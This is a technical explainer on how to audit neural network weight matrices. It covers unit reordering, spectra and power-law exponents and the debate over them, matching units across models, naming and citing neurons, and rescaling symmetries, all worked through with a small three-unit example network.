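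The unit energies, in turn, do not show whether units respond to the same input. A matrix with rows (3, 0), (4, 0) and (3, 0) has the same unit energies as the example, but all three of its units respond to the same input, and its singular values are 5.83 and 0. Comparing the two participation ratios shows how much the units' weights overlap. The matrix WWᵀ has the unit energies on its diagonal, and the squares of all its entries add up to the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values, which is 706 in the original example. The diagonal contributes 418, and the other 288 comes from B and C, whose weights point in the same direction. The participation ratio of the unit energies can therefore never be lower than that of the squared singular values, and the two are equal only if no two units' weights overlap.

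There is some evidence that trained layers contain structure that rotations would destroy. Hirst and Ramgoolam found that a simple Gaussian model, which stays the same under every rotation, fitted poorly after training. Their thirteen-coefficient model fitted better. It only has to stay the same under reorderings, and it includes quantities such as the sum of all entries, which is 10 in the example and 8 after the rotation in the table.

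### Comparing a layer with a random matrix

Singular values of 5 and 3 mean little without something to compare them with. The usual comparison is a matrix of independent random numbers, because that is what a layer looks like before training. If a matrix has N rows, M columns (no more than N) and entries with variance σ², and both dimensions are large, nearly all eigenvalues of WᵀW/N lie between

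σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))².

This is the Marchenko–Pastur law. With σ² = 1, the range is 0 to 4 for a square matrix, but only 0.25 to 2.25 for a matrix with four times as many rows as columns. In a finite matrix, the largest eigenvalue can fall slightly above the upper edge, but one well above it is evidence that training has put structure into the layer. In one layer of the classifier that Martin and Mahoney trained, the largest eigenvalue rose from about 3.2 before training to about 7.2 afterward.

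Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, argue that most of a trained weight matrix's spectrum is still random. In a classifier with three hidden layers of 512 units, the gaps between neighbouring singular values followed the pattern expected of a random matrix even after training. The singular vectors also looked random, except those belonging to the largest singular values.

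A normal pattern of gaps between eigenvalues does not show that a layer has learned nothing. Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, measured the gaps in a network before training, after training on correct labels, and after training on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. The gap statistic was 0.53 every time, although the share of eigenvalues above the random range rose from 0% before training to 6.4% with correct labels and 76% with shuffled ones. Thamm and colleagues make a similar point about their whole approach. If a network learns to copy another network with random weights, its own weights will look random even when it has learned perfectly.

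### The power-law exponent

In many large trained models, the eigenvalues extend past the edge of the random range in a long tail that thins out gradually. One way to describe such a tail is a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues λ above some starting point is proportional to λ^(−α). A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail, in which very large eigenvalues are more common.

The Hill estimator is a common way to compute α. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, give it for eigenvalues in ascending order, λ₁ to λₙ, as

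α = 1 + k / [ln(λₙ/λₙ₋ₖ) + ln(λₙ₋₁/λₙ₋ₖ) + … + ln(λₙ₋ₖ₊₁/λₙ₋ₖ)].

The auditor chooses a tail length k, divides each of the k largest eigenvalues by the (k+1)th largest, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The exponent is 1 plus the reciprocal of that average. Statisticians often use a slightly different definition that omits the added 1, so an auditor has to say which one they used.

The running example has only two eigenvalues, far too few for a tail but enough to show the arithmetic. With k = 1, the exponent is 1 + 1/ln(25/9), or about 1.98. Doubling every weight turns 25/9 into 100/36, which is the same ratio. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exponent therefore stays the same when the matrix is rescaled, as well as when it is rotated or reordered.

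The exponent depends on k, the number of eigenvalues in the tail. For the eigenvalues 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, tail lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give exponents of 2.44, 1.96, 1.72 and 1.58. Zhang and colleagues always use the upper half of the eigenvalues, and Loftus uses the top tenth. For one typical trained network, Loftus found exponents from 1.47 to 1.87 as the tail varied between the top 5% and the top 30%.

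WeightWatcher, the main open-source program for this kind of analysis, tries different starting points for the tail, fits an exponent for each, and keeps the one with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025, *SETOL*). This distance is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the fitted curve and the data. *SETOL* shows a layer of the image classifier VGG19 in which two quite different starting points fit almost equally well. In such a layer, a small change to the weights could make the program switch from one tail to the other and report a noticeably different exponent.

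The shape of a matrix also affects its exponent. Hu and colleagues give the example of the final layer of an image classifier, with 512 rows and 100 columns. Its eigenvalues span a narrower range than those of a square matrix, so its exponent comes out too high and the layer can look poorly trained when it is not. They correct for this by sliding a window of fixed proportions across every matrix and pooling the eigenvalues computed at each position. When they used the corrected exponents to decide how many weights to delete from each layer of the language model LLaMA-7B, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 79.4, compared with 96.0 when they used the uncorrected exponents.

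A sliding window makes the result depend on unit order. In the running example, a window two rows high covers A and B, then B and C, and the pooled eigenvalues are 16, 9, 25 and 0. If the order is C, A, B, the window covers C and A, then A and B, and the eigenvalues are 9, 9, 16 and 9. The difference may be small in a large layer, but an auditor who wants an exact invariant would need a method that ignores row order, such as averaging over all possible choices of rows.

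### The theory behind the exponent

People compute the exponent because of Martin and Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation. Regularisation is anything that keeps a model from merely memorising its training data, and according to the theory, training produces it without anyone adding it on purpose.

Martin and Mahoney describe how a layer's spectrum changes as this effect gets stronger. At first the spectrum looks random. Then some eigenvalues begin to leave the random range, and a few separate from it clearly. Next the range loses its sharp edge, until the whole spectrum has a heavy tail. If the effect goes too far, a few enormous eigenvalues dominate and the rest of the matrix collapses. Martin and Hinrichs attribute the heavy tail to correlations between weights rather than to unusually large individual weights, noting that the distribution of the weights is unremarkable.

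The main experimental support comes from varying the batch size, the number of training examples the network processes between updates. As Martin and Mahoney reduced it from 500 to 2 in a small image classifier, the spectra of its fully connected layers changed from random-looking to heavy-tailed, and accuracy on new images rose. This fits the theory, but smaller batches could also have improved accuracy and changed the spectra through separate mechanisms.

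Based on this theory, Martin and Hinrichs call layers with exponents between 2 and 6 heavy-tailed, and report that 80–90% of layers in large, well-trained models fall in this range. They consider 2 ideal and take a lower value as a sign that the layer may have overfitted, or adapted too closely to its training data. Sources disagree on the upper limit of the good range. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* puts it at 4 and describes layers above that as under-trained and nearly random. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) puts it at 5 to 6 and adds that it can depend on the matrix's proportions. Zhang and colleagues reverse the interpretation, calling layers with large exponents over-trained, while Hu and colleagues call them under-trained.

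### Objections to reading the exponent as training quality

Some researchers doubt that the tails follow a power law. If they did, the Hill estimate would settle at one value over a range of tail lengths. Thamm and colleagues found no such plateau in most of the trained layers they examined. Martin and Hinrichs reply that one would expect this if the tail's starting point and exponent are not fitted together.

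That reply does not settle the matter. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) compared the power law with other curves, using the same fitting package as WeightWatcher and the same distance measure to choose where the fit starts. In all 145 layers of the language model GPT2-Large, they could not distinguish a power law from a log-normal distribution, which has a different kind of tail. In their own small networks, the log-normal fitted significantly better. An inconclusive test does not rule out a power law, and the exponent can still roughly describe how quickly the eigenvalues fall off. But an exponent of 2 is harder to defend as a universal constant of good training if the power law may be the wrong curve.

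Mason-Williams and colleagues also tested whether the exponent is related to performance. They trained 100 networks with five hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits, and all layers had average exponents between 3.8 and 4.8, as the theory predicts. Then they reset one matrix at a time to its values from before training. Resetting the third, fourth or fifth matrix lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, but many of the exponents moved far outside the range of 2 to 6. When they filled the matrix with new random numbers instead, accuracy fell to chance, yet the exponents were spread much as they were in the first test. They repeated the second test on two large image classifiers and two versions of GPT2. The average rank correlation between a layer's exponent and the model's performance was between −0.13 and 0.01.

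A supporter of the theory could answer that the exponent describes the layer rather than the whole network. A reset layer is untrained, so an exponent outside the good range is correct, and the network did not need that layer's training very much. The resets also changed the networks slightly, unlike a reordering, which changes nothing. On this view, the exponent still indicates whether a layer has been trained, but imperfectly, since a small share of 10,000 untrained layers also had exponents between 2 and 6. However, the supporter would have to give up the claim that an auditor can judge a model's quality from it.

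Any matrix can be written as singular values together with their input and output directions. In a further experiment, which is harder to rebut, Mason-Williams and colleagues fixed the singular values so that the exponents were between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, or between 18 and 20, and trained only the directions. All three groups reached similar accuracy, about 90%. Unrestricted networks reached about 97%, so fixing the spectrum reduced accuracy, but the "good" range was no better than the others. In a related test, networks that could change only their singular values got 37% of the digits right. Most of what the networks learned was therefore in the directions, which an auditor discards by keeping only the spectrum.

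Good models often have exponents between 2 and 6. Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to the usual ways of choosing the starting weights and partly to the training algorithm. In their experiments, networks that started with higher exponents tended to finish with higher ones.

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* that the connection is real. They use the Bayesian free energy, a standard measure of how well a statistical model accounts for its data, where lower is better. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the network fits its training data exactly, they show that the free energy can be computed from the final layer's weights alone. With the best choice of one free constant, the free energy depends only on the ratio of the arithmetic mean of the squared singular values to their geometric mean. For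 squared singular values of 25 and 9, these means are 17 and 15. When they hold the constant fixed and model the spectrum with a particular heavy-tailed distribution, there is a best degree of heaviness, so their theory does not imply that a heavier tail is always better.

Their measure had a rank correlation with accuracy of −0.71 across a large set of image classifiers, −0.66 across six Pythia language models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models. But with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the models in each family also differ in size. The measure did not correlate with accuracy for vision transformers or for models trained with dropout before the final layer, and the older exponent-based measures did just as badly on these. It also followed test error closely during training, with correlations above 0.92, but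 Wilson and colleagues had set the free constant using the point at which test error was lowest, which an auditor without test data could not do.

These correlations are compatible with the experiments of Mason-Williams and colleagues, because spectra may vary with quality among conventionally trained models even if changing the spectrum does not change the quality. An auditor who relies on the correlations has to assume that the audited model was trained like the models compared. Even among small, conventionally trained networks, an exponent in the good range of 2 to 6 does not reliably indicate quality. In Loftus's experiment, the first layer of the network trained on correct labels had an exponent of 2.1, and the network classified 98.3% of new digits correctly. The same layer in the network trained on shuffled labels had an exponent of 3.5, but that network classified only 9.9% correctly.

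## What values attached to single units can support

A spectrum describes a whole layer, but an auditor who finds something odd may want to identify the hidden unit responsible. The auditor then has to report a per-unit value under an arbitrary index. Some claims depend on that index more than others, as four claims about the running example show.

The claim "Unit 2 has energy 16" is true if the file lists the units in the order A, B, C or C, B, A, because unit 2 is then B. It is false for the other four orders. In the order C, A, B, for instance, unit 2 is A, which has energy 9. The claim is about one particular file, and anyone with that file can check it.

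"Some unit has energy 16" is true in all six orders, so an auditor can make this claim without specifying the order.

Comparing unit 2's energy in two models is meaningless until someone has worked out which units correspond. Suppose the first model is the example network and the second is the same network with its units in the order C, A, B. Unit 2 has energy 16 in the first and 9 in the second, although the networks differ only in the order of their units.

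Energy alone cannot support the claim "Unit 2 matters for the output", because energy here measures only incoming weights. If B's outgoing weight were 0 instead of 2, its energy would still be 16, but B could not affect the output. Even with an outgoing weight of 2, B contributes nothing unless x₂ is positive, so its importance also depends on the inputs. The most direct test is ablation, which means setting a unit's value to zero and rerunning the network. At (1, 1), where the output is normally 8, ablating A gives 5, ablating B gives 0 and ablating C gives 11. At (1, 0), ablating B does not change the output.

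In a large model, ablating a single unit may reveal little. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, switched off neurons (hidden units of MLP blocks) in language models and found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. A neuron can therefore help recall a fact even if the model still gets the fact right without it. Testing groups of neurons can be more informative. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement.

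### Why the index says nothing about a unit's role

With ordinary training, a unit's index is not a clue to its job, because unit 2 does not tend to do the same job in every network of a given design. Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher (2018) proved this in *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* using exchangeability. A list of random quantities is exchangeable if reordering it leaves the joint probability distribution unchanged.

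The proof starts before training, when a program draws all the weights of a layer independently from one distribution. Any starting network is then as likely as a reordered version of it. Next, the proof shows that reordering the units and then taking a training step gives the same result as taking the step and then reordering. The two versions therefore stay reorderings of each other after every step and remain equally likely at the end.

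One training step on the running example shows why the order of the units makes no difference. Suppose the input is (1, 1), the correct output is 7, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.01. The network outputs 8, so the error is 8 − 7 = 1. Gradient descent lowers each incoming weight by 0.01 × error × the unit's outgoing weight × the input, and each outgoing weight by 0.01 × error × the unit's value.

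| Hidden unit | Incoming weights before | Incoming weights after | Outgoing weight before | Outgoing weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | (2.99, −0.01) | 1 | 0.97 |
| B | (0, 4) | (−0.02, 3.98) | 2 | 1.96 |
| C | (0, 3) | (0.01, 3.01) | −1 | −1.03 |

The calculation never uses a unit's position in the file. Tsuchida and colleagues show that this also holds for common variants of gradient descent, such as Adam, and for any batch size. The result does not cover inputs and outputs, which have fixed roles.

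An auditor who has not yet opened the file should therefore give B's job a one-in-three chance of being at unit 2. Likewise, in a layer of 1,024 units, the unit with the most energy is equally likely to be at any of the 1,024 positions. A and B still do quite different things, and training adjusts each unit in response to what the others do, so the units are neither alike nor independent.

*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) extends the argument to training with random batches, and concludes that training is equally likely to end at any reordering of a given solution. According to *Exchangeability in Neural Network and its Application to Dynamic Pruning* (2025), any parts of a network that can change places without changing its function are exchangeable after training if they were exchangeable at the start. Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Equivariant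 Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, add that the rule for when to stop training must also ignore the order of the units. They note that the symmetry holds for the probabilities, so a finite collection of trained networks need not look symmetric. In particular, networks that start from the same weights can end up with their units in similar orders, which is the basis of a statistical test for common origin.

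### When the index does carry information

The argument fails if training treats some indices differently. If a developer gives unit 1 a learning rate of zero, unit 1 keeps its random starting weights in every run, so an auditor who knows this can tell from the index that those weights are untrained. The index is informative too if training switches off high-numbered units more often than low-numbered ones. A developer might also sort the units by size after training, which the proof does not cover.

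Some network designs build in differences between units. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, study layers in which some weights are missing or frozen. Suppose the running example's design prevents unit 1 from receiving the second input. Units B and C use only that input, so it seems neither could be unit 1.

Whether this works depends on the data. If the two inputs are always equal, unit 1 can do B's job by putting a weight of 4 on the first input. Bürgin and colleagues show that differences between units can disappear like this when inputs are strongly related, as neighbouring pixels often are. The index may still carry some information if one unit needs much larger weights than another to do the same job, because training tends to favour small weights. For example, if the second input is always a tenth of the first, a unit that receives only the second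 needs a weight of 30 to do what A does with a weight of 3. After training, a unit that receives the first input would then usually do A's job.

### Averaging two copies of the same network

Comparing or combining networks by neuron index can give badly wrong results even when the networks compute the same function. For example, if one file stores the running example's neurons in the order A, B, C and another stores them in the order C, B, A, averaging the files position by position mixes A with C.

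| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights, order A, B, C | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 3) |
| Incoming weights, order C, B, A | (0, 3) | (0, 4) | (3, 0) |
| Average of the incoming weights | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 4) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Average of the outgoing weights | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Units 1 and 3 have no effect on the output because the outgoing weights of A and C have cancelled out. The averaged network computes 2 relu(4x₂), which does not depend on the first input. At (1, 0) it gives 0, while the networks in both original files give 3. At (1, 1) it gives the correct value, 8, so a test at that point alone would not reveal the error.

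Researchers measure this kind of damage with the loss barrier. They move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other, measure the loss at points along the way, and subtract the corresponding weighted average of the losses at the two endpoints. The largest difference is the barrier. Reordering one network to match the other often lowers the barrier.

A low barrier does not prove that the units correspond, though. Ito and colleagues describe very wide networks, with 8,192 units per hidden layer, that can be averaged without reordering if the outputs are also rescaled. This works because each network's activations have almost no effect through the other network's next layer of weights, so the two computations run side by side in the averaged network. A unit in the averaged network may therefore combine two unrelated units.

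### Matching units step by step

Alignment makes a comparison between models meaningful by finding which units correspond. Suppose an auditor receives the running example and a second file containing the network after the training step above, with its units in the order C, A, B.

The auditor first gives each unit a signature, a list of numbers that describes it without using its index. Here the signature can be the unit's two incoming weights and its outgoing weight, so A's is (3, 0, 1). The auditor then builds a cost matrix from the squared distances between every signature in one file and every signature in the other.

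| | Second file, unit 1 | Second file, unit 2 | Second file, unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22.1 | 0.001 | 25.9 |
| B | 10.2 | 26.1 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.001 | 21.9 | 9.7 |

The next step is to choose one entry from each row and each column so that the total is as small as possible. This is the assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly. Pairing each unit with its nearest counterpart could use the same counterpart twice. In this example the best assignment pairs A with unit 2, B with unit 3 and C with unit 1, for a total of about 0.005, compared with 57.9 when matching by index.

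Finally, the auditor reorders the second file to match the first. Comparing energies is now meaningful, and B's has fallen from 16 to about 15.84.

In a deep network, the best match in one hidden layer also depends on the matches in the layers above and below. The weight-matching method of Ainsworth and colleagues therefore matches one layer at a time while holding the others fixed. It repeats this until the matches stop changing, but the result may not be the best possible match.

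A model usually keeps its unit order through further training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model to find the neurons behind backdoors and other trained behaviours. Matching neurons by index works only if nobody has reordered the fine-tuned model's neurons.

### A case with drifting data

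Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, used alignment to ask whether classifiers' weights show how their training data changed over time. One set of classifiers sorted Reddit posts into six kinds of true or misleading content, and the other predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews. Guan divided the posts into 35 periods and the reviews into 56, and trained ten classifiers on each period with different random seeds. Each classifier had one hidden layer, with 1,024 units for Reddit and 256 for Yelp.

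The signatures combined each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. For each period, Guan averaged the signatures of the ten classifiers, matched every classifier to the average, recomputed the average, and repeated this until the matches stopped changing. Before this alignment, classifiers with the same seed clustered together regardless of period. Afterward, the classifiers clustered by period, and the periods formed a fairly smooth path.

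The clustering is weak evidence of drift, because Guan describes matching classifiers only within each period, and pulling ten classifiers toward a shared average would bring them closer together even if the data had never changed. The smooth path is better evidence, since unrelated unit orders in different periods would tend to disrupt it.

Guan also used the aligned weights to divide each timeline into phases, and tested the classifiers on data from other periods. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was averaged over the classes. It was higher when the training and test periods belonged to the same phase, by 0.109 for Reddit and 0.018 for Yelp. Dividing the timelines into blocks of about equal length gave differences of 0.104 and 0.017, so the weights improved the boundaries only slightly, and most of the benefit came from grouping neighbouring periods.

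### What matching cannot settle

The assignment algorithm always returns a complete set of pairs, including when some units have no clear counterpart. One way to check a pair of matches is to see how much the cost rises if they trade partners. If units with signatures g₁ and g₂ match units with signatures h₁ and h₂, swapping the partners raises the total squared distance by

2 (g₁ − g₂) · (h₁ − h₂),

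where the dot means multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. For B and C in the example, the increase is 19.88, so the match is clear.

The increase approaches zero when two units are nearly the same. Suppose we replace B with two units that each have incoming weights (0, 4) and an outgoing weight of 1. The network still computes the same function, but g₁ − g₂ is zero, so either match is equally good, and there is no fact about which copy corresponds to a given unit in another model. If the copies differ slightly, the algorithm will choose one match, but training noise may have determined which. An auditor can instead report that a pair of units in one model corresponds to a pair in the other.

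Units are harder to match when the networks learned different features. Ito and colleagues report that weight matching works poorly when one network learned to recognise handwritten digits and the other clothing, and when two networks learned different classes from the same set of images. The units may have no true counterparts. An auditor should therefore compare the mismatch that remains after matching with the mismatch that remains after matching networks known to be unrelated. Ito and colleagues propose a different reordering that merges such networks more successfully by reducing interference between them. This method does not look for similar units, so a good merged model is not evidence that the units at a given index do the same job.

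Even a correct match does not make all per-unit values comparable. Guan notes that ReLU units can also be rescaled without changing what the network does, and that the alignment did not remove these differences in scale. An auditor who reports that a matched unit has more energy also has to account for scale.

### Sorting units instead of matching them

Sorting avoids the need to match every pair of models. If everyone lists the units in a canonical order, such as from highest to lowest energy, then the first unit is B in all six files of the running example.

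A and C tie for the next position because both have energy 9. An auditor could break the tie using the incoming weights, but the order still wouldn't be stable. After the training step above, A's energy is about 8.94 and C's is about 9.06. If the tie rule puts A ahead of C in the original network, the step changes the sorted order from B, A, C to B, C, A. Comparing the sorted files by index would then pair A with C, although neither unit has changed much.

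Near-ties are unavoidable in wide layers. If 1,024 units have energies between 9 and 16, the average gap between neighbours is about 0.007. Rounding a single weight near 3 to bfloat16 can change its square by up to 0.047, enough to move the unit past several others.

Still, choosing one representative from each set of equivalent networks can help when studying many solutions. Niroomand and Wales (2023), in *Physics-Inspired Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, warn that reordering makes the size of an individual weight misleading, and they kept only one network from each equivalent set. They then looked for weights that hardly varied within a group of good solutions. In small networks that detect credit card fraud, they found three, all attached to the same input. Randomly altering these three weights lowered the area under the curve (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) from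 about 0.95 to 0.76. Altering three randomly chosen weights by the same amount lowered it to about 0.90 on average. Because inputs have a fixed order, Niroomand and Wales could identify the important input without identifying a hidden unit.

### Naming a unit by what it does

Auditors can identify a unit by a description, such as "the unit that detects the second input", instead of an index. In the running example, this description fits both B and C. Adding each unit's effect on the output distinguishes them, because B raises the output and C lowers it. In small clinical networks, the input value at which a unit switches on can also help identify it.

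For language models, this kind of naming requires neurons to have jobs that one can describe briefly. Many researchers came to doubt this because single neurons often respond to seemingly unrelated things, which they call polysemanticity. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that they had been too pessimistic. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, with older tools and an older model.

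Cammarata presents the 90% figure as a rough guide, since it depends on what counts as one job and whether one includes weak activations. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the neuron's final form might call these unrelated jobs. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch.

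Two studies published in November 2026 provide more systematic evidence. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their figure counts occasions and Cammarata's counts poles, so the two can't be compared directly. They also show how a name can go wrong. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" in answer to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John". As with B and C, a good name has to include the neuron's effect on the output.

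The other study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and then tested the descriptions. Given a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate in a passage when the alternatives were random text. Telling a neuron apart from others with similar functions is harder, and an auditor would need to do this to find a neuron from its description. Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons have one function or one that clearly dominates, but that some are genuinely polysemantic.

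A clear name for a neuron may still explain little of what a large model does. Tigges and colleagues could remove the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested for each token with only a 2.9% rise in the model's loss. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Each neuron could still have a single function, as Cammarata argues, but an auditor would have to understand many more neurons to explain one prediction. inneratom-ai had not yet published a test of the 90% figure itself.

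### How to cite a unit

Shone and Dunlap cite the "John" neuron as L28 n2760, meaning neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of a named model. This is enough for readers who download the same file, but it fails if someone later publishes a reordered copy under the same name. Adding the file's hash lets readers check that they have the right file before looking up the index. The citation should also give the array's name and whether counting starts at 0 or 1, because many programming languages count from 0, which makes B unit 1.

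Readers need a description of the unit's weights to find it in a reordered copy. B, for example, can be described as "the unit with incoming weights (0, 4), bias 0 and outgoing weight 2". The description must fit only one unit, so "the unit with energy 9" would not identify A. A complete citation for B could give the file's hash, "row 1 of W₁, counting from 0", and this description.

Someone could also have reordered a transformer's residual stream, as Sweeney did with seven models, changing the order of each neuron's weights. It is safer to multiply the neuron's outgoing weights by the model's output matrix, including any normalisation gains, and list the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Reordering the stream does not change these scores, and the tokeniser determines which token each score belongs to.

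## Other changes that leave behaviour the same

Reordering is only one way to rewrite a network without changing what it computes. In the running example, suppose someone doubles unit A's incoming weights, from (3, 0) to (6, 0), and halves its outgoing weight, from 1 to 0.5. A used to contribute relu(3x₁) to the output and now contributes 0.5 relu(6x₁), which is the same for every input. But the total energy of W₁ rises from 34 to 61, and its singular values go from 5 and 3 to 6 and 5. An auditor who compared the two spectra would see two different layers, although the networks' outputs are identical.

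The change works because relu(sz) = s relu(z) for any positive s. The bias must be scaled along with the incoming weights. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the rule that a unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights v becomes one with sw, sb and v/s. If A had a bias of 1 and only its weights were rescaled, its contribution at x₁ = 0 would drop from 1 to 0.5. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) gives the rule for any ReLU network without loops, with a separate factor for each hidden unit, so a layer of 512 units has 512 scale factors that anyone can set freely.

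### What each architecture allows

The possible changes depend on the function that the units apply. In the table, ω is a fixed frequency and φ is the nonlinear function in a gated MLP.

| Part of the network | Change that preserves the function | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit | (w, b, v) becomes (sw, sb, v/s) | s > 0 |
| Gated MLP unit, v φ(g·x)(u·x) | (u, v) becomes (cu, v/c) | c ≠ 0 |
| Tanh unit | (w, b, v) becomes (−w, −b, −v) | none |
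| Sine unit, v sin(ω(w·x + b)) | (w, b, v) becomes (−w, −b, −v) | none |
| Sine unit | b becomes b + 2πk/ω | k a whole number |
| Query and key matrices of a head | W_Q becomes W_Q C, and W_K becomes W_K (C⁻¹)ᵀ | C invertible |
| Value and output matrices of a head | W_V becomes W_V D, and W_O becomes D⁻¹ W_O | D invertible |

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), gives the rules for ReLU, tanh and attention, and Cha and colleagues give those for sine units. Tanh units allow sign flips because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), but not rescaling, because tanh(2z) is not 2 tanh(z). A sine repeats every period, so adding 2π/ω to the bias has no effect.

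A gated MLP unit multiplies a linear value from up_proj by a value from gate_proj that has passed through a nonlinear function. Multiplying the unit's row of up_proj by a nonzero constant c, which can be negative, therefore multiplies the unit's value by c, and dividing its column of down_proj by c cancels the change. In models whose gate function is SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, rescaling a row of gate_proj can't be cancelled this way, so an auditor can trust the spectrum of gate_proj more than the spectra of the other two matrices.

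Attention allows the most change, because nothing nonlinear comes between the query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, which have one row per coordinate of the residual stream. The score between two tokens depends on these matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Multiplying W_Q on the right by an invertible matrix C, and W_K on the right by the inverse transpose of C, therefore leaves the score the same. For a head of width 128, C has 16,384 entries, and almost any choice of them gives an invertible matrix. Models that encode word position by rotating the queries and keys allow fewer choices, since C must then commute with the rotations.

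Zhao and colleagues also list changes that need no compensation in another matrix. If batch normalisation follows a layer, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant has no effect, because the normalisation divides the constant out. In a classifier's last layer, adding the same vector to the weights of every output changes every score by the same amount, so the softmax function gives the same probabilities.

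### Which measures survive

The table below compares the running example with two rescaled versions. One doubles only A's incoming weights, and the other doubles those of all three units. In both, the outgoing weights of the rescaled units shrink to compensate.

| Measure | Original | Only A doubled | All units doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit energies, sorted | 16, 9, 9 | 36, 16, 9 | 64, 36, 36 |
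| Total energy of W₁ | 34 | 61 | 136 |
| Singular values of W₁ | 5, 3 | 6, 5 | 10, 6 |
| Stable rank | 1.36 | 1.69 | 1.36 |
| Power-law exponent, one eigenvalue in the tail | 1.98 | 3.74 | 1.98 |
| Incoming norm × outgoing norm, for A, B, C | 3, 8, 3 | 3, 8, 3 | 3, 8, 3 |
| The product W₂W₁ | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |

Mason-Williams and colleagues use uniform scaling to rule out a family of measures. Anyone can multiply all of W₁ by a constant and divide all of W₂ by it, so a layer's total energy and spectral norm can take any positive value while the function stays the same. They add that averaging a measure over both layers does not help. This is true of energies and spectral norms but not of their logarithms, because doubling W₁ adds as much to the average logarithm as halving W₂ subtracts. In the example, the product of the two spectral norms stays at about 12.2 when all three units double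 but rises to 13.7 when only A doubles. Averaging logarithms therefore protects only against uniform scaling.

Sign flips do not change energy or spectral measures, because flipping a row's sign leaves every squared weight the same and also leaves WᵀW, and therefore the singular values, the same. Means, extremes and quantiles do change. If the example used tanh, flipping A would lower the sum of W₁ from 10 to 4 and its smallest entry from 0 to −3. Whole-period shifts in a sine network change only the biases, so they do not affect any measure of the weight matrices, but they may affect a summary that includes the biases.

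A change of basis in attention can alter the energy and spectrum of all four matrices. Suppose a head of width two has a query matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) and an identity key matrix. Multiplying the first query coordinate by 3 and dividing the first key coordinate by 3 changes the singular values of the query matrix from 2 and 1 to 6 and 1, but leaves the attention scores the same.

### The exponent and single units

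Multiplying a whole matrix by a constant does not change its power-law exponent. Zhang and colleagues proved this and tested it on Llama-2-7B by multiplying query matrices by random constants and dividing the key matrices by the same constants. Similarity scores based on the exponent stayed at 1, while scores based on norms or on cosine similarity fell. Neither the proof nor the test covers multiplying each unit's weights by a separate constant.

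That case is different because it changes the ratios between eigenvalues. Doubling A's incoming weights changes the eigenvalues from 25 and 9 to 36 and 25, and the exponent goes from 1 + 1/ln(25/9), about 1.98, to 1 + 1/ln(36/25), about 3.74. A smaller factor can change the exponent more. If A's incoming weights grow by a factor of 1.6, the eigenvalues are 25 and about 23, and the exponent is about 13, far outside the range of 2 to 6 that is supposed to indicate good training. One unit has much less influence in a wide layer, so moving the exponent this far would require rescaling many units.

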